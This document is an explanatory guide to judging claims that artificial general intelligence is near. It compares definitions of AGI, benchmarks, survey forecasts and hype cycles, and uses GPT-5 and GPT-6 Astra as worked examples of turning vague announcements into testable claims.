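# How to Judge Claims That AGI Is Near

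## What AGI means and what kinds of claims are made about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. The term distinguishes it from AI that does one job, such as playing chess or finding tumours on a scan. Company leaders, researchers and commentators regularly make claims about AGI. Some predict the year it will arrive, some estimate progress towards it as a percentage, and in 2026 several announced that it is already here. The term also has financial consequences. TechSpot noted that contract clauses at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether someone has "achieved" AGI.

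People who use the term AGI disagree about which people a machine has to match, on which tasks, and whether it needs a body. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

### Four working definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open whether "most" is measured by hours worked, wages paid or number of occupations. It also doesn't specify which year's job market to use, which matters if AI makes some kinds of work so cheap that they stop being economically valuable. The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of principles by OpenAI's chief executive from April 2026, still names AGI in the company's mission but doesn't define it.

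*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running estimate of progress by the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human and can also act on the physical world through a body. Thompson's median human is a 30-year-old woman from India with an IQ of about 100. She cannot build a house, but she can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, two tasks that serve as tests for AGI. Elsewhere on the same page, Thompson defines AGI much more strictly, as a machine at least as good as any human in practically every field. A machine could meet the median definition years before it met the strict one.

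*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills ("versatility") and its level in each ("proficiency"). The paper divides cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision, hearing and several kinds of memory, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. The definition excludes motor skills and touch. It also excludes specialised professional know-how, because it is meant to describe "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

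The large surveys of AI researchers use another term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what will be adopted. The wording does not exclude manual work, and the research group Epoch AI says it seems to include robotics.

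| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | On which tasks | Body needed? | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, not specified further | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |
| Median human | An average person | Practically every field | Yes | No |
| Well-educated adult | One educated person | Ten groups of mental abilities | No | No |
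| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | In effect, yes | Yes |

Surveys can define the same term differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", in a 2012–2013 survey. Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required only that the machine carry out *most* professions *at least as well as* a typical human. The dates from that survey and the later one are therefore forecasts of different events.

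Changing the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades even when the event barely changes. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked part of their sample the HLMI question and another part when all *occupations* would become fully automatable. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. The researchers do not know why. The occupation group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but neither difference obviously accounts for 69 years. A headline that says only that experts expect human-level AI by some year leaves out the question's wording, which moved the answer most.

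### One system under four definitions

A hypothetical AI can do any job a person does at a computer. It writes software, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and answers customers, all better than the staff it replaces and at a tenth of the cost. But it has no body, and it retains nothing new, so someone has to give it Monday's conclusions again on Tuesday.

This system has a good claim to be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It qualifies if most economically valuable work is done at a computer. Someone who counts hours worked worldwide could reasonably say it doesn't, because farming, building and care make up a large share of those hours. It doesn't meet Thompson's definition because it cannot work a coffee machine. It also fails the well-educated adult test, because it cannot store new memories, which is one of the ten abilities tested. It is not HLMI because it cannot install the wiring in a house.

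If that system also had a lasting memory and did well on the other nine abilities, it would be AGI by Hendrycks's definition, but its status under Thompson's and the surveys' definitions would not change. A household robot with the mental and manual abilities of an average person would be AGI by Thompson's definition. It would fall far short of HLMI, which would require it to perform surgery better than surgeons, and it would probably fail the charter's definition too, because an average person does not outperform trained workers at most of their jobs.

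HLMI is the hardest of the four to reach, and a machine that reached it would more or less automatically meet the other three, which have no fixed order. Evidence that AI is close to one of them may be of little use in judging how close it is to another.

### Benchmarks and uneven ability

Much of the evidence in these arguments comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let people compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with humans. Epoch AI describes several. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python software projects, and the score is the share that the AI fixes. OSWorld has 361 simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench sets open-ended machine-learning problems and scores solutions on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level that human experts reached.

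A score means nothing without its scale. The best RE-Bench result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is above the experts' baseline. The best OSWorld result was 72.6%, which is the share of chores completed, not a comparison with people. Neither number measures how close AI is to AGI. Epoch AI adds that RE-Bench tasks are unusually "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, so a high score does not show that AI can take over real research.

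An AI system's ability also varies a great deal between kinds of task, in ways that would be surprising in a person. Someone who is brilliant at mathematics can nearly always remember a conversation from last week. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. They call such a profile "jagged".

Physical tasks make the contrast sharper. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later, Google DeepMind presented robot software that controls a whole humanoid body. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* lists the software's success rates as 40% at sealing a ziplock bag, 92% at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in, though the two light bulb tasks are practically the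 same for a person.

The olympiad models and the robot are also separate systems. Someone who says that "AI" can do advanced mathematics and handle light bulbs is combining the abilities of several systems, but most definitions of AGI describe a single system.

"Near" is hard to define because tests show that AI abilities are at very different levels, not at one point on a single scale. A system with full marks on nine abilities out of ten and 0% on the tenth would average 90%, which sounds near, but it would fail any definition that requires every ability. Neither the average nor the lowest score shows how long the tenth ability will take. Researchers might close the gap in a month, or it might be the hardest problem of the ten.

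### Forecasts, percentages and declarations

Claims about AGI come in three main kinds, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

A **dated forecast** is a statement that a named event will happen by a named date. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey on progress during 2025 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Such a forecast can be settled only if outsiders could recognise the event. Before the deadline, there is only indirect evidence, mainly the trend so far and the forecaster's record on earlier questions.

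Careful forecasters attach a probability to their predictions. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. That implies a 40% chance that it arrives between those years and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2047 or never. Newspapers tend to shorten this to "experts expect human-level AI in 2047", which presents the midpoint of a very wide spread as a definite date.

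Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves to get their forecast. They asked half the people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The midpoint was 17 years away with the first question and 34 years away with the second. Expert probabilities on this subject are rough, and a difference of a few years between two surveys may mean nothing.

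A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. This alone does not show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about that often.

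A **percentage-of-AGI claim** expresses progress toward AGI as a percentage. Thompson's countdown stood at 98% in July 2026, while Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of 57% the year before. Supporting such a claim requires a written list of the components that make up the 100%, the weight of each, and a reproducible score for each. Using the percentage to estimate the time remaining also requires an argument that the last points will come as fast as the earlier ones did.

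A **declaration** is a statement that AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made one in March 2026: "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." According to Keegan, in *Jensen Huang: We have achieved AGI now... sort of*, Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when an AI could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Fridman had in mind a company worth a billion dollars, and Huang pointed out that "you didn't say forever", as quoted by TechSpot. So Huang was declaring that an AI could build a very valuable company that might not last, which matches none of the four definitions above. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported another declaration, OpenAI's September greeting to its customers, "Welcome to the AGI era".

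Academics make declarations too. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" if one compares them fairly with people and sets aside a bias towards human ways of thinking. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of this case rests on benchmark scores, and that good results on particular tests under controlled conditions do not establish generality. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how well the systems cope outside the tests. It is also about what "general" has to mean, which more test results will not resolve.

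A declaration that AGI has arrived concerns the present, so anyone can check it now, unlike a forecast. How to check it depends on the definition. If AGI must manage *every* task, one ordinary task that the best system cannot do, such as the light bulb example, is enough to refute the declaration. If it must manage *most* valuable work, that example proves nothing either way, and the check requires a representative sample of that work, with people doing the same tasks for comparison.

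Some statements, as worded, fit none of the three kinds. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI". This sounds like a forecast, but it gives no date, so AGI's failure to arrive by any particular year would not prove it wrong.

### Two errors and seven steps

People can be too quick to believe claims about AGI or too quick to dismiss them. A student might abandon a profession because a chief executive said it would be gone in two years, or a government might budget for growth that does not come. By contrast, an employer or ministry that dismisses every announcement will be unprepared when one turns out to be right. Both errors deserve equal care, because a habit that protects against one usually makes the other more likely.

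Nor does a flat discount for hype solve the problem. The respondents to the AI Digest survey, who leaned towards rapid progress, guessed too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about the technology. Marking all their answers down would have improved one and made the other worse. Each claim needs its own examination, and the order matters, since nobody can choose the right test for a claim before knowing what it asserts:

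1. Restate the claim so that a later observer could settle it: which definition, which system, by what date.
2. If it contains a percentage, find out what the percentage is made of.
3. Compare the claim with benchmark scores.
4. Compare it with how AI performs on real work.
5. Look up the claimant's earlier predictions and score them.
6. Revise one's own forecast, by as much as the evidence warrants.
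7. Tell other people what to expect, with the uncertainty left in.

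## How waves of AI hype form

Hype is public expectation that exceeds what the evidence available at the time supports. It comes in waves because researchers, investors, journalists and rival companies react to one another, and each reaction gives the others a reason to expect more. The same process can also push expectations too low.

### From a real advance to a promise

A wave of hype usually starts with a technology that works. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published measurements suggesting that language models improve as developers make them larger, and ChatGPT's success two years later seemed to confirm this. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that such visible progress lent credibility to much larger claims about AGI.

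The developers then show the advance to outsiders, choosing an example that works well. Viewers tend to guess what else the system can do as they would with a person. AI abilities are more uneven than a person's, so even an honest demonstration can leave a false impression.

The next stage is a promise about what the technology will do. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), discusses research on how such promises change what people do now. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology has shown practical value, when its developers need investment but have no sales to point to. Harro van Lente, who reviews this research in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, has also described how promises become obligations. Once a laboratory wins funding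 by saying something is possible, its funders expect it and its staff plan their work around it.

AGI attracts very large investments. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the 2025 round the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up at the time, and adds that venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise.

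Press coverage tends to drop the conditions that researchers attach to their claims. "Could in principle" becomes "will", and a result on one task is presented as a result about intelligence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern in missile guidance, which he called the "certainty trough". The engineers who built the systems knew their weak points, and supporters of rival systems doubted them too. The most confident people were those who trusted the programme but did not do the technical work. Investors and journalists who depend on company briefings are in much the same position.

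If one company says AGI is two years away, a competitor that says ten may look slow to investors and recruits, so it has a reason to shorten its own forecast even if nothing has changed in its research. An observer who hears five company leaders agree may count their forecasts as five separate pieces of evidence when four of them are responses to the first.

After that, the technology often delivers less, or later, than people expected. According to the Expectations Network's *About the network*, early hype in new fields often proves "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Nik Brown describes biotechnology researchers as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment".

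Hype about an ordinary product ends when customers get the product. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is different and calls it a case of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time and so can't be checked in the present. Vagueness helps sustain the hype because people with different hopes can support the same project. The paper lists some of the predictions. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI could come as early as 2026 or much later, and in June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it would begin to happen in 2030.

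Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines like these often reflect funding cycles and competition. That may be true, but the list doesn't establish it, since it mixes different people's views of different events and doesn't show anyone moving a date because of a funding round. The paper also calls AGI "not technically feasible", although it cites researchers on both sides. The idea of deep hype fits best where a claim has neither a date nor a definition, and Legg's forecast has a deadline.

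### Gartner's curve and how analysts draw it

The best-known model of a hype wave is the hype cycle, which the advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995 to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe its five phases. The first is the "technology trigger", such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, when typically only prototypes exist. Media coverage and start-ups then multiply until the "peak of inflated expectations". Early products fail in public, and interest drops into the "trough of disillusionment". During the "slope of enlightenment", companies that persist learn what the technology is good for. Often well under 5% of potential users have adopted it as this phase begins. The last phase, the "plateau of productivity", starts when about 30% have.

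Gartner's hype cycle chart uses the same curve for every technology, although it looks like a graph of data. The company's analysts decide together where to place each technology on the curve. Linden and Fenn write that in the early phases, the analysts rely more on the amount of hype than on how mature the technology seems. In 2003 the vertical axis showed "visibility", but Gartner now says it measures expectations.

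The model also allows many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Normal" ones take five to eight years, and "long-fuse" ones may take one or two decades. "Ghost" technologies get stuck in the trough because too few people want them, and some technologies die out before the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, and Linden and Fenn gave artificial intelligence as an example. A technology can also move backwards. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner had moved cloud AI services from the slope in 2023 back to the trough in 2024. Gartner attributed the change to the arrival of many new generative AI products.

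Each exception is reasonable enough. Together they make almost any history compatible with the model.

### What tests of the curve have found

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most of them go through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. But that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), did something different, according to its abstract. It used Gartner's charts for 2008–2017 to calculate six sets of indices, including a ranking of the technologies. Even if most of the 151 did move through the stages on those charts, that would show only where Gartner's analysts had placed them.

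Other reviews of Gartner's charts have been less favourable. The investor Michael Mullany wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) after searching for a retrospective of the annual charts and finding none. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on the charts, Mullany could find only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, that had followed the curve more or less as drawn. Over 50 appeared in only one year. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* summed up how Gartner's predictions had fared as "Not that well." *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searched Gartner's own records for hype cycles and found inconsistencies. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also found that six in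 ten of those that fall into the trough don't recover.

A vanished entry may mean only that Gartner lost interest, so it helps to measure attention independently. Van Lente and two colleagues did this in 2013 for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns differed a great deal. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) compared a mathematical account of the curve with publication data on OLEDs, the light-emitting devices in many phone screens. The fit was good "at least at a qualitative level", but the test covered only one technology, and the paper reports that earlier attempts to verify the curve had little success. In *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, expectations overshoot because media attention raises them. This shows that the mechanism can produce the curve's shape, but the study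 describes the evidence on how often it does so in practice as "mixed".

Overall, many technologies attract more excitement than they can justify at first, and a minority follow the whole curve.

Fitting the curve to a technology is easy in hindsight, because someone who knows the history can choose where the wave began, how long it lasted and which dip counts as the trough. People also tend to pick technologies they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that recovered. A forecaster doesn't have hindsight, and at the bottom of the trough, a technology that is about to recover can look just like one that is finished.

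Generative AI is a good example. Gartner judged in June 2024 that it had passed the peak, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, and much of the press agreed that summer. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, expected the change to be painful but "not a bad thing". Linden and Fenn had written that shares in a technology's companies are fairly cheap in the trough, so a reader who trusted the chart might have waited for prices to fall. Eight months later, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, was also sceptical of AI's benefits, but he more accurately predicted that the hype would continue for a while.

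Some of Gartner's other work is easier to check, such as its report that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and that more than 60% expect to within two years. Another survey then could show whether they did.

### The perceptron and the Lighthill report

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which paid for the research, presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to reporters. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple artificial neurons. After about fifty attempts in the demonstration, the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Later in the article, Rosenblatt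 said that conscious machines were possible "in principle".

Rosenblatt's team later built a perceptron that could recognise simple shapes. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a different approach to AI, published a book proving that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks, such as judging whether all the parts of a figure are connected. American funding for neural networks dwindled and did not recover until the 1980s. Historians disagree about how much of this decline the book caused, since funding had already begun to shift to Minsky's approach. Although the press had been badly wrong about the 1958 machine, the funders who lost interest were also wrong about the method, since today's language models are neural networks.

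Britain's wave of AI hype ended with a government-commissioned report. By the early 1970s researchers had programs that could plan and hold a conversation about toy blocks on a simulated table, and Minsky and Herbert Simon had predicted human-level machines within about a generation. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report found that no part of AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

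Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Each object added to a problem multiplies the possibilities a program must search, so a method that works with ten blocks may be useless in a warehouse. The council then withdrew support from most British AI research, and only a few university groups kept going. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a government computing initiative. Lighthill was largely right about the programs of the time, but the cuts left Britain with fewer people to look for better ones.

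### The case of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had asked the public in January to lower its expectations of AGI, but he did much to raise them before the launch. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that the new model had answered a question he didn't quite understand, and that he had felt "useless relative to the AI". On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch he said that using GPT-5 was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. That comparison made the headlines, although he also told reporters that the model still lacked something important for AGI, because it did not keep learning after its release.

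GPT-5's launch went badly. One chart in OpenAI's presentation showed a score of 52.8% as a taller bar than one of 69.1%. GPT-5 was several models, with a "router" that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned at length. The router broke on the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users posted its mistakes, such as miscounting the letter b in "blueberry". Many were also angry that OpenAI had removed an older model they were fond of, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

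Within ten days, coverage had moved from the poor launch to whether AI progress might be ending. *The New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Altman told journalists that investors were overexcited about AI. Then a report from a group at MIT seemed to show that 95% of companies were getting nothing from generative AI, and technology shares fell.

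The measurements available that month did not show a stall. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 model from April. That was in line with the trend of recent years, or slightly above it. Epoch AI found a large gain on benchmarks from GPT-4 to GPT-5, similar to the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It felt small because OpenAI had released several models in between, so users compared GPT-5 with a model that was four months old.

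The launch was a poor test of whether larger models were still better, though many commentators also read it as one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI also already had a stronger model, an experimental one it had not released, which had achieved a gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad in July.

Progress continued over the following months. In September, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university programming contest, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes, roughly double GPT-5's figure from less than four months earlier. In February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 14.5 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging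 from 6 to 98 hours, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but even the low end was far above GPT-5's original result. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

The critics were right that GPT-5 was not AGI and fell short of its advertising, and that many companies were struggling to make money from AI. Their mistake was to infer from a disappointing product that the technology had stopped improving. A model can fall well short of its maker's promises and still be better than its predecessor, so only a comparison with earlier models can show whether progress has slowed.

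The wave of doubt formed much as a wave of enthusiasm does. It began with a real problem, the botched launch. Users then picked out the most striking failures, journalists generalised from them, and other outlets followed. People who relied on that coverage in August 2025 would have been badly prepared for February 2026.

### What boosters and critics stand to gain

Companies that build AI need money years before the systems they promise exist, and they can raise it more easily if investors believe AGI is near. A planned stock offering gives them another reason to encourage that belief. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and the *Financial Times* reported in December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own. But American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks in writing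 and can face lawsuits over misleading statements, so a prospectus may be a more sober source than an interview with one of the company's executives.

Recruitment also encourages hype, because the best researchers can choose between employers and many want to work where the breakthrough will happen. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in saying so, since it made his team look valuable and loyal.

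Critics have audiences and reputations to protect, though they don't usually have billions of dollars at stake. A writer whose readers subscribe for scepticism will probably lose some of them by saying that a model is very good. A scholar who has argued for twenty years that a method cannot work has a lot to lose if it does. Some critics also have a competing approach to defend, as Minsky and Papert did. News organisations can profit from both hype and scepticism.

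Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings about danger also serve AI companies, because a technology that might end the world must be powerful, and those who warn about it can present themselves as its responsible guardians. This may describe some executives, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton much less well. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

None of these motives makes a claim false. Altman had strong motives to exaggerate in July 2025, but OpenAI did have an unreleased model that could win an olympiad gold medal. People who stand to gain from a claim are often the only ones who have seen the evidence for it.

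A speaker's motive affects how strong a statement is as evidence. If a chief executive would say "we are close" whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change a listener's estimate of how near AGI is. It should lower the estimate only if executives say this more often when progress is poor, yet many sceptics lower theirs anyway. It is usually better to set the statement aside and look for evidence that the speaker doesn't control. The same applies to a critic who would have called any new model a disappointment.

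### Tracing a claim to its source

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a senior executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The description came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős's problems, but Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, which is useful but very different from solving the problems. Weil deleted the post. Even so, the episode was a poor guide to what later models could do. In January 2026 GPT-5.2, used with a proof system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for another problem on the list with little human help.

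Many articles similarly misread the sceptics' figure of 95%, concluding that 95% of AI pilots fail. The MIT report did say that 95% of organisations were getting no return, but its best-known evidence concerned AI tools built for particular business tasks. It said that 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to regular use. Far more organisations, about 40%, had deployed a general chatbot.

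In both cases, a few minutes with the original source would have caught the error. These questions help:

1. Who said it first? Did that person see the system at work, run the study, or hear about it from someone else?
2. What were the exact words? "Could", "in principle" and "on this task" often disappear early, and a word such as "unsolved" may have a special meaning in the original.
3. Who was the audience, and what was the question? Huang's declaration, for example, answered a question about building a billion-dollar company.
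4. What did people drop when they repeated it? With a percentage, the missing part is often what it is a percentage *of*. With a demonstration, it may be the number of failed attempts or the amount of human help.
5. Do the later reports add any evidence? Ten articles that all rely on one post are worth no more than the post.

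## Restating a claim so that it can be tested

A claim in its original wording usually needs additions before two people who disagree about AGI could agree on how to settle it. Whoever restates the claim supplies those additions, so a fair critic picks a reading that the speaker would probably accept and says which parts are new.

### Seven details to write down

"AI can now do a bookkeeper's job" sounds clear enough, but nobody could check it without knowing seven more things.

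1. Which system, including the version, the settings and the software around the model. Otherwise a defender can cite whichever system did best at each task. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, are the highest it reached at any effort setting, and the notes warn that the set-up can behave slightly differently from ChatGPT.
2. Which tasks. Bookkeeping includes entering invoices, but also phoning a supplier about an invoice that makes no sense. If nobody lists the tasks beforehand, each side will choose them after seeing the results.
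3. Which people the system has to match. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, replied "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). An average adult sets a much lower bar than a qualified bookkeeper.
4. What success rate. METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 was for succeeding half the time. For succeeding 80% of the time, it was under half an hour.
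5. Under what conditions, meaning cost, time and human help. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. Human help is easy to overlook, but a person who checks every entry is still doing part of the job.
6. By what date. Declarations need one as much as forecasts do, since critics may otherwise test an older model and supporters a newer one.
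7. Who judges, and from what evidence. Without a judge, both sides can look at the same result and announce that they were right.

With these details, the bookkeeping claim might become: "On 1 December 2026, this product, at its default settings, closes the monthly accounts of 50 randomly chosen small firms for under $100 each, with no human corrections. At least as many of the accounts pass an audit as when qualified bookkeepers prepare them, and the auditors don't know who prepared which." Someone who finds this too strict can change the numbers, but only before the audit.

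### What Brockman said at the Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, held a briefing for reporters and made several different statements about AGI. Much of the coverage merged them into one.

Brockman's most cautious claim was that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he added it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. If people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, he said, "I think it's going to be about this time", and perhaps "about this model".

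Brockman went further when speaking for himself. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as leaving it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualifies, then saying "I think we're there." Fried reported that he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had declared AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company says the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) also attributed the "AGI era" to the company. But Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, and quoted Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

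Android Authority's version fits the evidence best. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in *The New Stack* quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In OpenAI's written announcement, "AGI" appears only in the names of benchmarks. So OpenAI's president said he personally believed AGI had arrived, but the company did not officially say so. Still, he was promoting a company product at a company event, so reporters understandably treated his view as OpenAI's.

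Brockman repeated the claim in mid-September to the investment firm a16z. *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported him as saying that humanity has entered the AGI era, and that the main question is shifting from when AGI will come to how people should use it. This is a translated paraphrase, so we can't tell from it whether Brockman dropped his earlier hedges or the reporter did.

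The word "era" makes the claim hard to test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads it as a historical claim and compares it to the start of the smartphone era, which began with a phone that couldn't do most of what phones do now. On that reading, the era could have begun even if Astra failed any number of tests. The prediction about hindsight is a little easier to test, since someone could survey experts in September 2028 and ask when AGI was created. But the survey would measure experts' opinions, and they might still be using different definitions.

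### The claim under OpenAI's charter

"I think we're there" is the statement most worth testing, and the natural standard is the definition in OpenAI's charter: autonomous systems that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. In the coverage, Forlini changed this to performing *all* economically valuable work *as well as* or better than people. Requiring all such work makes the standard far harder to meet, though letting a system merely equal people makes it easier. Constantin used the "smarter than humans" version instead, which gives readers a third standard for the same model.

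IT之家 splits the charter's definition into two requirements. The system must carry out fairly complete pieces of work by itself, and it must do better than people across most of the economy. Brockman's main example at the briefing was computer use, in which Astra operates ordinary software through the screen as a person does. He said it could fill out forms and get through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". That is evidence of autonomy and speed, but much weaker evidence that the finished work is better than a professional's or that Astra can do work that doesn't involve spreadsheets.

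A testable version of Brockman's claim could read as follows:

> On 3 September 2026, the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sells to businesses could do more than half of the paid work in the United States, measured by wages, better than experienced people in the same jobs. It needed only the files and instructions that a new employee would get, and cost no more than the employee. Reviewers from each occupation, hired by an organisation with no stake in OpenAI, compared the work without knowing who had done it. They preferred Astra's work in at least 60% of comparisons and found serious errors in it no more often than in the people's work.

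Nearly everything in this restatement after the model's name was added to the original claim. Brockman might object to the 60%, or to using American wages, and it would be useful to know which.

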